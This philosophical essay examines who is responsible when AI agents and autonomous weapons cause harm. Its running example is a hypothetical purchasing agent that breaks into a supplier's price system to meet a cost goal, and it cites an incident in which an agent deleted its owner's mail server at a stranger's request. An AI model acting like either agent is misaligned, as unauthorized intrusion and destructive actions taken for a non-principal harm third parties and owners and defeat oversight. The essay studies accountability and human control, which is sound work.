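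In one incident in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. There is a good case that the person who asked controlled this outcome, at least if the agent would have complied in similar situations. The owner controlled only whether there was an agent that strangers could ask. Under Himmelreich's test, both can have control, over different outcomes, but the test does not determine how their responsibility compares. Most people would hold the stranger more responsible, because he wanted the server gone and the owner did not know about the request.

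If another agent gives the order, there is no stranger to hold responsible first. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that trigger one another's behaviour, which spreads responsibility across owners, users and designers. Suppose the firm also runs a planning agent that reads the accounts every Monday and tells the purchasing agent to cut costs. No person gave an order this week. One can still say the manager gave a standing order when she installed the two agents, and that she renews it every day by leaving them on. That is a fair description if she still works there and remembers them. But if she left last year and no one has looked at the settings since, her successor never gave the order, though he could have withdrawn it. His responsibility looks more like that of someone who neglected a duty to check, which is not the ground Himmelreich relies on.

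### Whether answering for a broad risk is enough

A defender of Himmelreich can reply that a person who creates a broad risk is still answerable for what comes of it, and that its breadth may even count against her. The manager could have let the agent read suppliers' catalogues but not log in to anything, capped its payments or required an employee's approval for every message. She controlled the range of possible outcomes as well as whether to use the agent at all. If a break-in was possible because she gave the agent more access than buying paper requires, she cannot object that there were too many possible outcomes for her to answer for each one.

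I think this is the strongest part of the case for the manager's responsibility. The objections about overlap don't undermine it, because other firms' agents have nothing to do with how much access she gave her own. It also explains why the supplier may rightly ask her for reasons. She can say why she connected the agent to the firm's payments, why she set no limits and what she checked, even if neither she nor anyone else can say why the agent went into the price system.

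This reply is weaker against those who believe in gaps. As Oimann explains, they use the term narrowly, to mean that individual users cannot be held morally responsible for particular outcomes. They can accept that the manager is responsible for the access she granted and still say that no one is responsible for the break-in. In Random Killing, it would be absurd to separate responsibility for the decision from responsibility for the outcome, because whatever happened was going to be a murder. It is not absurd here, because a person can have good reasons for granting access and no good explanation for what happened as a result.

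Blame is even harder to establish. Everyone who starts a car controls a small risk of killing someone. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare a drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. The sober driver is not to blame, and they conclude that a blameless accident falls within the range of acceptable risk, however terrible it is. They add that we may accept less risk from machines than from people, because we forgive some failings in people that we need not forgive in machines. If they are right, the manager's control over the risk makes her a candidate for blame, and whether she deserves it depends on whether the risk was acceptable. In the purchasing agent example, the manager took ordinary care. Himmelreich's argument therefore does not show that she is to blame, unless such agents require more than ordinary care.

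The law treats the choice of a machine in much the same way. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), one might hold people responsible for an AI system because they chose it as their means, but legal responsibility for machine failures depends on foreseeability and precautions. The same work cites Fraser and Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only if one party has both knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. A commander who has trained with a drone and read its test results may have both. In the purchasing case, the manager and the developer each have something the other would need to be blameworthy. The manager decides on access but may know little about how the agent fails, while the developer has seen it fail in tests but does not know which accounts the manager will connect.

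So the reply succeeds against the claim that no one has control when a machine makes the decision. It works well for a commander whose weapon can do only a few things, all of them grave, but less well for the manager. It makes her answerable for the access she gave the agent without settling whether anyone is to blame for the break-in.

The self-employed programmer has both the knowledge and the control that are divided in other cases. She could have withheld the agent, its access or the instruction, which is all the control Himmelreich requires of a commander, and she knows the agent better than anyone. If the risk was still reasonable to take, she would most naturally call the break-in an accident.

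## The reply that weapons are tools and their errors accidents

The programmer can call the break-in an accident only if accidents differ from responsibility gaps. Several philosophers and lawyers think they don't. They argue that a weapon is a tool, and that when a tool does harm, either someone made or used it badly or the harm is an accident of a kind people have always lived with.

### Machines that carry out decisions

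According to Oimann, the international lawyer Marco Sassòli holds that weapons are objects and soldiers are subjects, with no sliding scale between them. He and Patrick Nagler would treat civilian deaths from an autonomous weapon just like those from a conventional one. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson holds that autonomous systems essentially do not exist and that we should see them as tools. Leveringhaus, in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), describes autonomous weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers have made.

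Others think the machine replaces the soldier, not the rifle, because it can take steps that no one wrote down. Both views are partly right. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), Leveringhaus explains that a weapon programmed to destroy enemy tanks can attack only tanks, though it is hard to predict which one, where or when. The weapon's programmer chose tanks as targets, but no one at the purchasing agent's developer made any decision about suppliers' price systems for the agent to carry out.

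Calling something a tool implies only that the thing itself is not to blame. If the head flies off a hammer and injures a passer-by, the maker may be at fault, or the carpenter, or nobody.

### Robillard's dilemma

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the philosopher Michael Robillard argues that people who believe in the responsibility gap have an incoherent idea of a weapon, one that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. He gives a shorter version of the argument in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*. He tries to cover every possibility by saying that a weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or is not.

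If the weapon is not a moral agent, the people who built and deployed it are responsible for the harm it causes to the extent that they knew or should have known of that harm and could have acted otherwise. If no one could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, morally the same as any unforeseeable equipment failure in battle.

Suppose instead that the weapon is an agent, which for Robillard means it can guide itself by moral and other reasons and have responsibilities, rights and interests. Then it is responsible for its actions in proportion to its autonomy, and we might seriously wrong it by switching it off or sending it to fight for us.

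Robillard seems to have left out minimal agents. No one holds a dog responsible for tipping over a vase with its tail, as Lauwaert and Oimann point out in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, borrows a fairly easy test for agency, on which an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two do not match. He thinks that AlphaGoZero, a program that plays Go, probably passes, because it represents the board, aims to win and picks its moves accordingly. So a machine can decide things without being responsible for them, unless "genuine decision" means one for which the decider is responsible. In that case, Robillard is right only by definition.

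He can accept all of this. A minimal agent is not an agent in his morally relevant sense, so it counts as a tool, and either the people behind it are responsible for its errors or the errors are accidents. But he then has to show that a machine's minimal decisions never weaken those people's responsibility, which Sparrow denies.

Robillard's account of the people has a bigger omission. He considers harms that someone should have known about and harms that "no rational agent could have possibly foreseen", but many harms fall between the two. Every car maker, for example, knows that some of its cars will kill someone. The purchasing agent's developer is in a similar position, and the example supposes that it was reasonable to sell and use the agent anyway. One could stretch "accident" to cover harms from reasonable risks, but Robillard doesn't say which risks are reasonable.

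He also says that we should judge an autonomous weapon as we would a social institution, since it makes no moral difference whether a computer or an office full of workers carries out a set of decision procedures. This helps if the firm has a purchasing department with a rule book. If the rules reward savings and forbid nothing, we should look to whoever wrote them. But in the office, a clerk has to log in to the supplier's system, and he can refuse, or take the blame if he doesn't. And the developer trained a model instead of writing rules, so there is no rule-writer to question.

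Robillard's practical warning applies better to general AI agents. He fears that talk of responsibility gaps encourages designers and officers to see a weapon's acts as separate from their own decisions, and so stop asking whether they were at fault. An AIhub article similarly complains that people who explain an AI failure by the system's "autonomous nature" turn attention away from human choices about training, permissions and deployment, which are the choices the supplier would want to ask about.

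### How reliable a machine has to be

Simpson and Müller (2015) give an account of reasonable risk in *Just War and Robots' Killings* and reply to Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. Someone who hands a learner the car keys and walks away is negligent, even if the learner can nearly drive. Similarly, Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Simpson and Müller think that people who deploy nearly autonomous weapons are responsible for unjust killings for the same reason.

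Simpson and Müller illustrate their own view with a bridge. No engineer can build one that withstands everything, so someone must decide how reliable it should be by weighing the cost of building it against its value, the expected losses from its failure, and who would bear them. Simpson and Müller call this required reliability the tolerance level. A bridge might have to last 100 years, in temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, under vehicles of up to 5 tons. If it collapses in ordinary use because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If it collapses because someone drives a 7-ton truck over it, the driver is responsible. But if it collapses after rain expected only once in 300 years, no one is at fault, because the money needed to prevent the collapse was better spent elsewhere.

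We sometimes cannot judge from a single failure whether a product meets its tolerance level. The malaria drug mefloquine can cause hallucinations. Suppose its tolerance level is 1 patient in 1,000. If a patient named Andy hallucinates, we cannot tell whether the drug meets that level until we know how many others took it and how many of them hallucinated. Simpson and Müller hold the company responsible for Andy's hallucinations because it sells a drug that it knows can cause serious harm. It may owe him compensation, but it is not to blame if the drug meets its tolerance level.

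Oimann counts them among those who treat such harms as accidents for which no one is responsible. That description fits the example of the bridge in the rainstorm, but they ultimately claim only that no one is blameworthy. They call the result a "blameworthiness gap" and deny that it makes using the weapon wrong.

Simpson and Müller require that the weapon expose civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible. A weapon can meet the first condition even if it creates a new danger, just as villagers below a new dam are better off if they are now less likely to drown. Reducing the total number of deaths is not enough. In a case they take from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 people can be expected to die. Another lowers the expected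 deaths to 11 but raises the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000. Simpson and Müller object to the second policy because it cannot be justified to that million.

These conditions are demanding for the purchasing agent, since the firm gets the savings and the supplier bears the risk. At the rates imagined earlier, the agent breaks in twice as often as a human buyer, so the firm should not use it, however much it saves. If the agent broke in half as often as a human buyer, and no one could feasibly make it safer, the firm could use it, and a supplier that lost $1 million would have no one to blame. The conditions may be too strict where only money is at stake. Simpson and Müller rely on the fact that no compensation can make up for a civilian's death, but the firm or its insurer can repay $1 million.

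### A tolerance level without a task

Simpson and Müller define a robot's required reliability for each task, and they want governments to set the level and license weapons after testing. But a general agent has no fixed task. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that even a rifle has no single level of reliability, because it may jam more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more often still in a sandy desert. An agent's conditions of use vary far more, because they depend on the accounts it can reach, the instructions it receives and the content of the websites it visits.

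A regulator could instead set acceptable levels for particular kinds of harm, as with a drug's side effects. It might require that agents enter other people's systems without permission in no more than 1 job in 1,000. To be 95% confident that an agent met this standard, a tester would need to see about 3,000 jobs in a row without a break-in, and the result would hold only for jobs like those in the test. Covering 100 combinations of task and access would take about 300,000 jobs. A large developer could probably run that many to test for break-ins, but it could not test for a harm that no one had thought to list.

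A manager cannot check her agent against a tolerance level that no one has worked out, even if that level is the reliability morality requires and so exists whether or not anyone has written it down. In practice the seller sets the level when it decides the agent is ready for sale, and the manager sets it again when she decides what the agent may access. Neither of them bears the supplier's loss. Simpson and Müller would put some of the blame on the government, because they think officials who fail to regulate autonomous weapons are to blame for killings that would not have happened with a sufficiently reliable weapon.

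### Accidents that serve a goal

"Accident" is an odd word for what the agent did. The agent entered the price system because that was a way to cut costs, whereas rain that damages a bridge does not look for its weak point. The agent did not obviously malfunction either. It pursued the goal the employee had set, by a means that no one at the firm wanted.

Still, one event can be deliberate for one party and an accident for another. A dog that snatches a sausage from a market stall means to take it, but for an owner who was holding the lead carefully, it is bad luck. The firm could describe the break-in the same way. The case would still fit Himmelreich's definition of a gap, so the firm would in effect be saying that the gap need not trouble us.

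The agent's purpose matters more when we ask what people could have foreseen. An agent told to save 10% will look for ways to save money, and some of the most effective are ones a decent buyer would never consider. Whoever sets the goal can therefore ask in advance which shortcuts might achieve it. Leveringhaus likewise thinks commanders know their weapons are likely to behave in unforeseen ways, though he allows that taking this risk may be reasonable. A manager who thought about the shortcuts and blocked those she could can claim much more plausibly that the result was an accident than one who never asked.

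### Police dogs and purchasing agents

Köhler's comparison with animals came out of a disagreement with the philosopher Sven Nyholm. Nyholm thinks that current AI has "supervised agency", meaning that it pursues goals according to rules while someone with authority can stop it or take over. He concludes that the person and the machine act together, like an adult and a child who rob a bank while the child holds the gun. Köhler agrees that current AI has supervised agency but denies that the person and the machine act together. He argues that two agents act together only if each intends that they do the thing together, and a driverless car needs no such intention to take its passenger home. On his view, the passenger is using the car, just as the adult is using the child in the robbery.

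People have long used minimal agents as instruments. Köhler's examples include horses for travel, dogs for finding drugs and cats for controlling pests. Anyone who trains and sells police dogs has to train them well enough for the job, make sure a handler can control them, and warn buyers about the risks. The handler has to know those risks and keep the dog from harming bystanders. A trainer or handler who neglects these duties is responsible if the dog hurts someone. If everyone has done what they should and the risk was low, Köhler calls the harm an accident and denies that there is a responsibility gap. Others have proposed that the law also treat AI as an instrument when assigning responsibility. Köhler thinks the duties should be stricter for AI, because designers and users have more control over a machine than a trainer has over a dog.

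In his view, unpredictability is no obstacle. No human can predict the moves of a strong chess program, but those moves do no harm. Sending out an armed robot with no idea of what it will do is reckless. Most cases lie between these two. If a dog and a randomly behaving machine that is not an agent each have a 5% chance of harming a bystander, he sees no moral difference between using one and using the other.

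Intelligence alone therefore does not invalidate the comparison, because an instrument's ability to plan does not matter if the risk is the same. But planning makes the risk hard to know. A handler knows roughly what a dog can do, and can use a muzzle and a lead. No one has similar knowledge of an agent that can work out its own route to a goal, and no one can say whether its chance of doing harm is 5% or 0.05%.

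The manager can tell her agent in one sentence to stay out of other companies' price systems, which nobody can tell a dog. Because the precaution is so easy, she looks careless if she did not take it. But if she did and the agent broke in anyway, she begins to look less like a dog handler and more like the manager of a disobedient human buyer, except that there is no buyer to blame. The better an agent understands instructions, the closer the case comes to the one Sparrow described.

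Köhler's argument also assumes supervision. Someone at the firm can always stop the agent, which may be enough for Nyholm's definition. But the longest stretches of unattended work that Anthropic recorded lasted more than 45 minutes. A handler who let an attack dog run loose for that long could not excuse himself by saying he could have called it back.

### Gaps that people already tolerate

Patrick Taylor Smith accepts that autonomous weapons can cause deaths for which no one is accountable. As Oimann summarises his argument, such deaths already happen routinely, because human soldiers also act in ways their commanders did not order and could not have anticipated. Dan Saxon finds it ironic that people worry about accountability for autonomous drones while tolerating similar gaps for other complex weapons. He adds that a drone's recording system might make it easier to establish who is criminally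 responsible.

Smith and Saxon have a good reply to anyone who thinks that armies now account for every death. But the fact that we tolerate some responsibility gaps is a poor reason to accept more, and Sparrow objected to weapons that would make deaths without a culprit typical, not to occasional ones.

The argument is weaker still for the purchasing agent. A frightened soldier who shoots a civilian by mistake may have an excuse, so a human army has a responsibility gap too. But a human buyer who breaks into a supplier's system normally has no excuse, so replacing him with an agent removes the person we would have blamed. Saxon's remark about records still applies, since we could learn from a log of the agent's actions who gave it which access, though not whether giving that access was wrong.

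### Responsibility for design and for use

Oimann's main reply to those who deny the responsibility gap is that responsibility for design does not replace responsibility for use, any more than a manufacturer's duty to make a safe weapon replaces a soldier's responsibility for how he uses it.

She aims this at Köhler, Roughley and Sauer (2017), among others, who argued that we can always hold responsible those who risked the harm or made some minimal causal contribution to it. If many people contributed, they would hold each to account to a small degree. In the break-in, both developers, the manager and the employee would each bear a little responsibility. But the company that made the browser also contributed causally, which suggests that a minimal contribution is not enough for blame. Several small shares might also fall well short of what a human burglar would bear, and da Silva would call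 the difference a partial gap.

Köhler's later view avoids the problem, as does Simpson and Müller's, because both give makers and users separate duties and allow that sometimes everyone has fulfilled them. Neither view has to make the designer answer in the user's place. Both hold that when makers and users have done what they ought, having no one to blame is not a gap in responsibility.

Oimann adds that autonomous weapons blur the line between maker and user. Engineers now settle in advance some of the targeting decisions that soldiers used to make, and commanders may one day adjust a weapon's settings in the field. She thinks critics have not explained how developers can be responsible as users. But the blurring also gives the critics a possible reply, since engineers who make decisions about a weapon's use could plausibly be responsible for that use.

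General agents further blur the line between design and use. A human buyer decides on the spot whether a saving is worth trespassing in someone else's system. When an agent does the buying, its developer has already influenced that decision through training, though without this supplier in mind, and the manager does some of the designing when she writes the agent's standing instructions. The developer and the manager each take part in both design and use, but neither decided to break in.

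Of these arguments, Simpson and Müller's holds up best when applied to civil life instead of war, since it was drawn from civil examples, bridges and medicines. Its central step is that no one deserves blame for failing to provide more reliability than morality requires, and this doesn't depend on commanders, supervision or a human workforce that already leaves gaps. Köhler's rules of care transfer almost as well, but they depend on people being familiar with what the instrument can do, as they are with dogs but not yet with general agents.

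Simpson and Müller's argument lacks a tolerance level when applied to a general agent, but a firm can partly supply one by limiting what the agent may do. An agent that may only read suppliers' catalogues, draft emails and spend up to a fixed sum has something close to a task, and someone can test how often it goes wrong. A firm that connects its agent to everything cannot defend itself by claiming to have met a standard of reliability, because no one could have worked one out. Even the careful firm has to accept, as Simpson and Müller do about weapons, that some harms will leave no one to blame.

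## Answering without fault, and whether gaps matter

Even when no one is to blame for a break-in, someone at the firm can still explain what happened. Several philosophers build on this idea, accepting that sometimes no one is to blame for harm a machine causes and looking for something else that people owe to those harmed. Others doubt that these gaps in blame matter much.

### Signing in advance

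In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a senior officer or politician could accept responsibility in advance for everything an army's robots do. This agreement, which they call a "blank check", would be a condition of her post and would expose her to blame and punishment even if she had no other causal link to the robots' actions. They compare her with a patient who takes on the risks of an operation by consenting to it, and with anyone who takes on duties by accepting a job.

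Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, objects that blame requires fault. Whether an officer deserves resentment depends on whether she did something wrong, not on whether she volunteered for it. Criminal law does sometimes convict people without fault, but mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma, unlike killing prisoners. The law also tends to place the costs of a dangerous activity on whoever gains most from it, which is rarely the commander. Letting officers decline would make the arrangement fairer, but the gap would return whenever one declined.

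These last objections are weaker in civil life. The firm gains most from the purchasing agent's savings, and there is little stigma in paying a supplier. A director could promise in advance to cover any loss the agent causes to other companies, and those companies could hold the firm to it. But this promise to pay would not make her blameworthy for a break-in she took every reasonable care to prevent.

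### Taking responsibility afterwards

Kiener thinks people can still take on one kind of responsibility, answerability, by an act of will, even after the harm. He models this on promising. According to the philosopher David Owens, promises bind us because it is good for people to have authority over what others owe them. Someone who receives a promise can insist on it or release the other person from it. Kiener argues that people who have been harmed have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, which they can then demand or waive. Otherwise their injury looks like a natural misfortune or an insurance claim for a damaged object. Only someone involved in making or using the machine can take on this duty, since an apology from a stranger might be insulting.

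The manager could therefore tell the supplier that she will answer for the break-in. That would be generous, but if she, the seller and the developers all keep quiet, the supplier has no claim on any of them.

In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Trystan Goetze makes the duty less optional through the idea of moral entanglement. Goetze argues that computing professionals are so bound up with the systems they design that they ought to take responsibility for the harm those systems do, even when they are not to blame for it. Sparrow's comparison of programmers with parents whose children have left home can support this view as well as his own. Such parents are not to blame if their grown son robs a neighbour, but many would feel that they owed the neighbour something. How far entanglement extends is less clear. A developer that has sold the same agent to thousands of firms is only loosely connected to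 any one break-in, while the manager is closely connected to it despite having designed nothing.

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. Oimann reports that he thinks we can, in a sense, sanction machines as well as people, by restricting where they operate, withdrawing permissions or rewriting their code, even though they cannot suffer as we do. She objects that today's systems are not genuine moral agents. The firm should withdraw the purchasing agent's access after a break-in, but that protects other suppliers without giving the one already harmed an answer.

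### The lorry driver and the light switch

Kiener's later account removes the element of choice. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, defends what he calls strict moral answerability. A person is morally answerable for a harm if:

1. she caused it; and
2. she had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

His main example, which he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver caused the death, and everyone who drives has a duty to guard against collisions, so he owes the child's parents an answer. He may need to say only that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control. This differs from strict liability, under which evidence of care makes no difference. A driver who shows that he was careful escapes blame, though he still has to answer to the parents.

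The argument for this starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that a reason we fail to act on still gives us reason to do the next best thing. Someone who cannot take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had every reason to keep the child safe, and now that he can't, the next best thing is to answer to the parents. If he shrugs the death off as bad luck, he disrespects them, and they can blame him for that. Kiener calls this the best explanation of such cases but not a knockdown argument. A critic might agree that it would be callous to walk away, but say that the driver owes the parents only sympathy and the facts, as a witness might. Kiener replies that a witness gives a detached report, whereas the driver has to explain what he was doing and why.

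Strict answerability also covers the two officers whose drones would each have destroyed the village alone, and who both failed Himmelreich's test for control. Kiener counts each officer as a cause and as fully answerable. He says the same when people contribute to a harm that none of them would have caused alone. In one of his examples, an engineer's software speeds a car up when the fog briefly clears, and the car's owner has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, and both people have to answer for it. He concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many answerable people.

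The purchasing agent case has this kind of abundance. The supplier could question the manager and both developers, and each might truthfully say that they took care and are sorry. But those three answers could satisfy the supplier less than one full account from somebody who knew what had happened.

Whether Kiener's two conditions make someone answerable depends mostly on the one about obligation. The man who flipped a switch and set off an explosion caused it, but no one has a duty to guard against explosions when turning on a light. The conditions therefore do not make him answerable, but they are only sufficient, so he could still be answerable on other grounds. The manager falls somewhere between this man and the lorry driver. Everyone knows what drivers must guard against, and drivers learn it before they get a licence, but there is no settled list of what the manager of a purchasing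 agent must guard against. Kiener's conditions make her answerable for the break-in if her duty is to prevent harm to other companies, but not if it is only to prevent bad purchases.

### Tracking and tracing

An account of how people should control machines could help to fill in that list. Campaigners and governments have called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, meaning that humans should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so responsible for them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) complain that no one has explained what this requires. Having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

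The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Himmelreich also borrowed the idea of tracking from Nozick, but he asks whether the harm depends on the commander's order, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether the machine would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different. The purchasing agent tracked the firm's wish to save 10%, but not a reason that any decent manager would have added, that other companies' private systems are off limits.

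The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it is able to do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, a pilot must check before take-off that the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do his duty in an emergency, and the designers must make it possible for him to check. Tracing fails if programmers know a weapon's limits and assume the commander will allow for them, but the commander does not know them. The developer and the manager divided knowledge and control in much the same way, so the purchasing agent probably fails this condition too, unless the seller taught the manager how the agent goes wrong.

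Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly sends out a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may fully control it and is to blame for what it does.

### Rules written before the agent starts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is the Secretary Agent, which handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies, and schedules or declines meetings, dozens of items an hour. She could check each one, but spending a minute and a half on each of 40 items would take the whole hour, so she might as well answer the letters herself. If she only looks at overall patterns occasionally, she keeps the benefit of delegating but may notice harm too late.

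Checking every step perfectly would still miss some of what goes wrong. Suppose the agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice, yet supervising students is one of the leader's main duties. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had already distinguished the reasons close to an action, such as a full calendar, from the more distant plans and commitments that the action ought to serve. A self-driving car might brake and merge perfectly but still fail to serve its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

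Baum and colleagues therefore want the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, to do much of her supervising before it starts. She writes a normative agenda, which sets out four things: the purposes of the job, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and the circumstances in which it must stop and ask. Afterwards she reads the record of what it did, notices what she forgot to say, and revises the agenda. For the purchasing agent, a first version might read:

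- Purpose: cut purchasing costs by 10% without losing reliable suppliers.
- Limits: use only prices that suppliers publish or send to the firm.
- Values: treat suppliers as the firm would want them to treat it.
- Stop and ask: before logging in anywhere new, or signing a contract that lasts more than a year.

Writing this down helps only if training or outside barriers, such as blocked websites, make the agent follow it. An agenda can also fail at four points, in what Baum and colleagues call bridging failures.

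| Failure | What goes wrong | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda leaves out something that the principal's role required | The principal |
| Translation | The system does not turn the agenda into a form that the agent can use | The developer |
| Compliance | The agent does not keep to the agenda while it works | The developer |
| Inspection | No one checks the agent's record against the agenda | The principal if she skipped the check, the developer if the record was unreadable |

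If the manager never mentioned other companies' systems, the break-in began with a failure of specification. If she did mention them but the software didn't pass the rule to the agent, it was a failure of translation. If the agent received the rule and broke in anyway, it was a failure of compliance. If the agent had been trying passwords for weeks and nobody had looked, inspection failed as well. The scheme helps the supplier ask better questions, though only the developer may be able to tell whether the agent never received the rule or disobeyed it.

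Sometimes harm occurs without any of these failures. Baum and colleagues hold that the principal is still answerable, though not to blame. Shoemaker would disagree, because he thinks a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against the harm, and no one can respond to a danger she could not foresee. Baum and colleagues reply, following Kiener, that the principal had an earlier opportunity, when she was deciding what precautions to take. This reply works for the kinds of danger she was already guarding against, but it is less convincing for a wholly unexpected kind of harm, because she had no chance to take precautions against it or to stop it.

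They consider the objection that people might fill in agendas and inspection records just to satisfy a regulator, creating only an illusion of control. They admit that nothing in their proposal prevents this, but claim that it becomes easier to detect, since an outsider can see whether an agenda gives reasons or merely lists rules, and whether anyone read the record for patterns. An outsider would first need access to those documents, and the supplier has no such access.

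Their reply about moral luck is similarly modest. Luck still matters, but it now lies in whether the agenda happened to anticipate the cases that arose. In their view the principal is answerable however things turn out, and luck affects only whether she can justify herself, can offer an excuse or must accept blame. In practice, luck also affects whether anyone asks her to answer. If two managers write the same agenda and only one of their agents breaks in, only that agent's manager has to deal with an angry supplier.

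Baum and colleagues also limit their account to a single human principal, so it does not yet cover institutional principals or groups of agents that negotiate with one another. It therefore fits the self-employed programmer well. She may call the break-in an accident, but she wrote the agenda and has to explain it. The account fits the forty-person firm only if one person there, such as the manager, really decides what the agent may do.

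### What the supplier still lacks

Suppose the manager does everything this account requires. She tells the supplier why she bought the agent, shows it the agenda and the record, apologises, and adds a rule against logging in to anything new. If that rule already existed, she can say so and show that she checked the agent's work every week.

The supplier now knows why she used the agent, but it may still not know why the agent broke in, because she can give reasons only for her own decisions. According to Baum and colleagues, the supplier is still owed an answer even if she cannot reconstruct how the agent reached its decision. But the supplier also wanted the reason for the break-in, and perhaps no one knows it. Khomkhunsorn (2025) holds in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* that AI leaves a gap in accountability but not in culpability, which is nearly the opposite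 of Kiener's view. If he is right, the duty to answer is weakest in the cases where the supplier most needs an explanation.

The supplier is also still missing $1 million. Baum and colleagues leave compensation open, saying only that their account identifies people one could press a claim against. Oimann argues that paying without fault cannot satisfy victims' resentment, which is the retribution gap again. A company that has lost money probably feels less resentment than a family that has lost a child, and might well prefer a cheque to an apology. Even if the supplier were paid, there would still be no one who did wrong, and whether that is a loss at all depends on what blame is for.

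### Reasons not to mind

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era* (2022) asks what would be so bad about a future with much less human responsibility. Peter Königs raises a similar challenge in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asking those who believe in gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they matter. He tries to answer the two worries he considers most important, that gaps have bad consequences and that they violate the principles of just conduct in war.

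His challenge is harder to meet for the purchasing agent than for a weapon, because with no deaths to answer for, only the worry about consequences remains. People who expect no blame may take less care, but a rule about who pays could make them careful without blaming anyone. That leaves Kiener's point about disrespect. A firm that treated the break-in as something nobody had to answer for would wrong the supplier, even if it paid promptly and its agent never broke in again. A duty to answer removes that wrong, so a gap in blame seems tolerable here as long as there is no gap in answerability.

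Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that we should sometimes welcome a gap. Some choices are tragic because no option satisfies every competing moral claim. People cope by pretending that the choice was not tragic, by making it and living with the burden, or by handing it to someone else, who then has to carry it. A machine carries no such burden, so handing it the choice can leave people with less to bear. But we get this benefit only if we do not then look for a human to hold responsible.

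If a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it equally, letting a machine choose might spare her years of guilt that would have helped neither family. The break-in was not a tragic choice of this kind, because no serious moral claim favoured entering the price system. A human buyer would simply have been wrong to do it. Danaher's argument better suits another of the agent's decisions, which is choosing between two small suppliers that both depend on the firm when it can keep only one. The manager might be glad to let the agent pick. Even then, someone chose the criteria, and the supplier that lost the contract could reasonably ask who that was.

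In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Hindriks and Veluwenkamp propose replacing the notion of a responsibility gap with that of a control gap, which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. Baum and colleagues aim to close such gaps with their own account.

A control gap does not depend on anyone being harmed. A firm that lets its agent use any password it finds has a control gap from the first day, but a responsibility gap only after a break-in. The idea of a control gap is therefore more useful to a regulator, or to a manager deciding what to allow. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Simpson and Müller's tolerance level was hard to set for an agent with no fixed task. The idea also does little to help the supplier. If the agent was within acceptable limits, the supplier learns why nobody will apologise, and if it was not, the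 supplier still has to ask who is to blame.

### Someone with an agent on her phone

These duties are heavy even for a firm. Suppose a woman asks an agent on her phone to find her cheap concert tickets, and to get them it opens forty accounts on the ticket site and locks other buyers out. She caused this in some sense, so under Kiener's account she is answerable if she had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

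She can hardly do what the research leader does. If her agent runs ten errands a day with fifty steps each, approving all 500 steps at ten seconds apiece would take her almost an hour and a half, and she would soon be approving them by reflex. Writing an agenda and reading the records would take less time but more skill. Baum and colleagues accept that asking this much of a person without support will fail in practice. They think employers, regulators and better tools must provide that support, but a consumer has no employer to provide it and uses whatever tools come with the agent.

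The lorry driver's duties seem fair partly because he trained for a licence and chose the work. The woman with the phone has no training, and the company that sold her the agent may have advertised that she needed none. That company also decided what the agent does when she gives no instructions, so in effect it set most of her agenda. Baum and colleagues leave open whether shipping such defaults gives developers a share of the principal's duties. Under the tracing condition, developers would have to share them, because someone must understand what the agent can do and she doesn't.

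She should still be able to say what she asked for and which accounts she connected. If she ticked a box allowing the agent to do whatever it takes, the locked-out buyers may fairly ask her why. But they should ask the company first about the forty accounts themselves.

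## Commanding soldiers and deploying agents compared

The woman with the phone lacks an army officer's rank, staff and training in supervising others. The law can also punish an officer who lets his soldiers commit crimes. Several replies to Sparrow rely on the relationship between officers and soldiers. Nyholm, for instance, thinks we should see a military robot as working under human supervision and authority, as a soldier does. Whether such replies apply to the purchasing agent depends on whether an ordinary firm has anything like military command.

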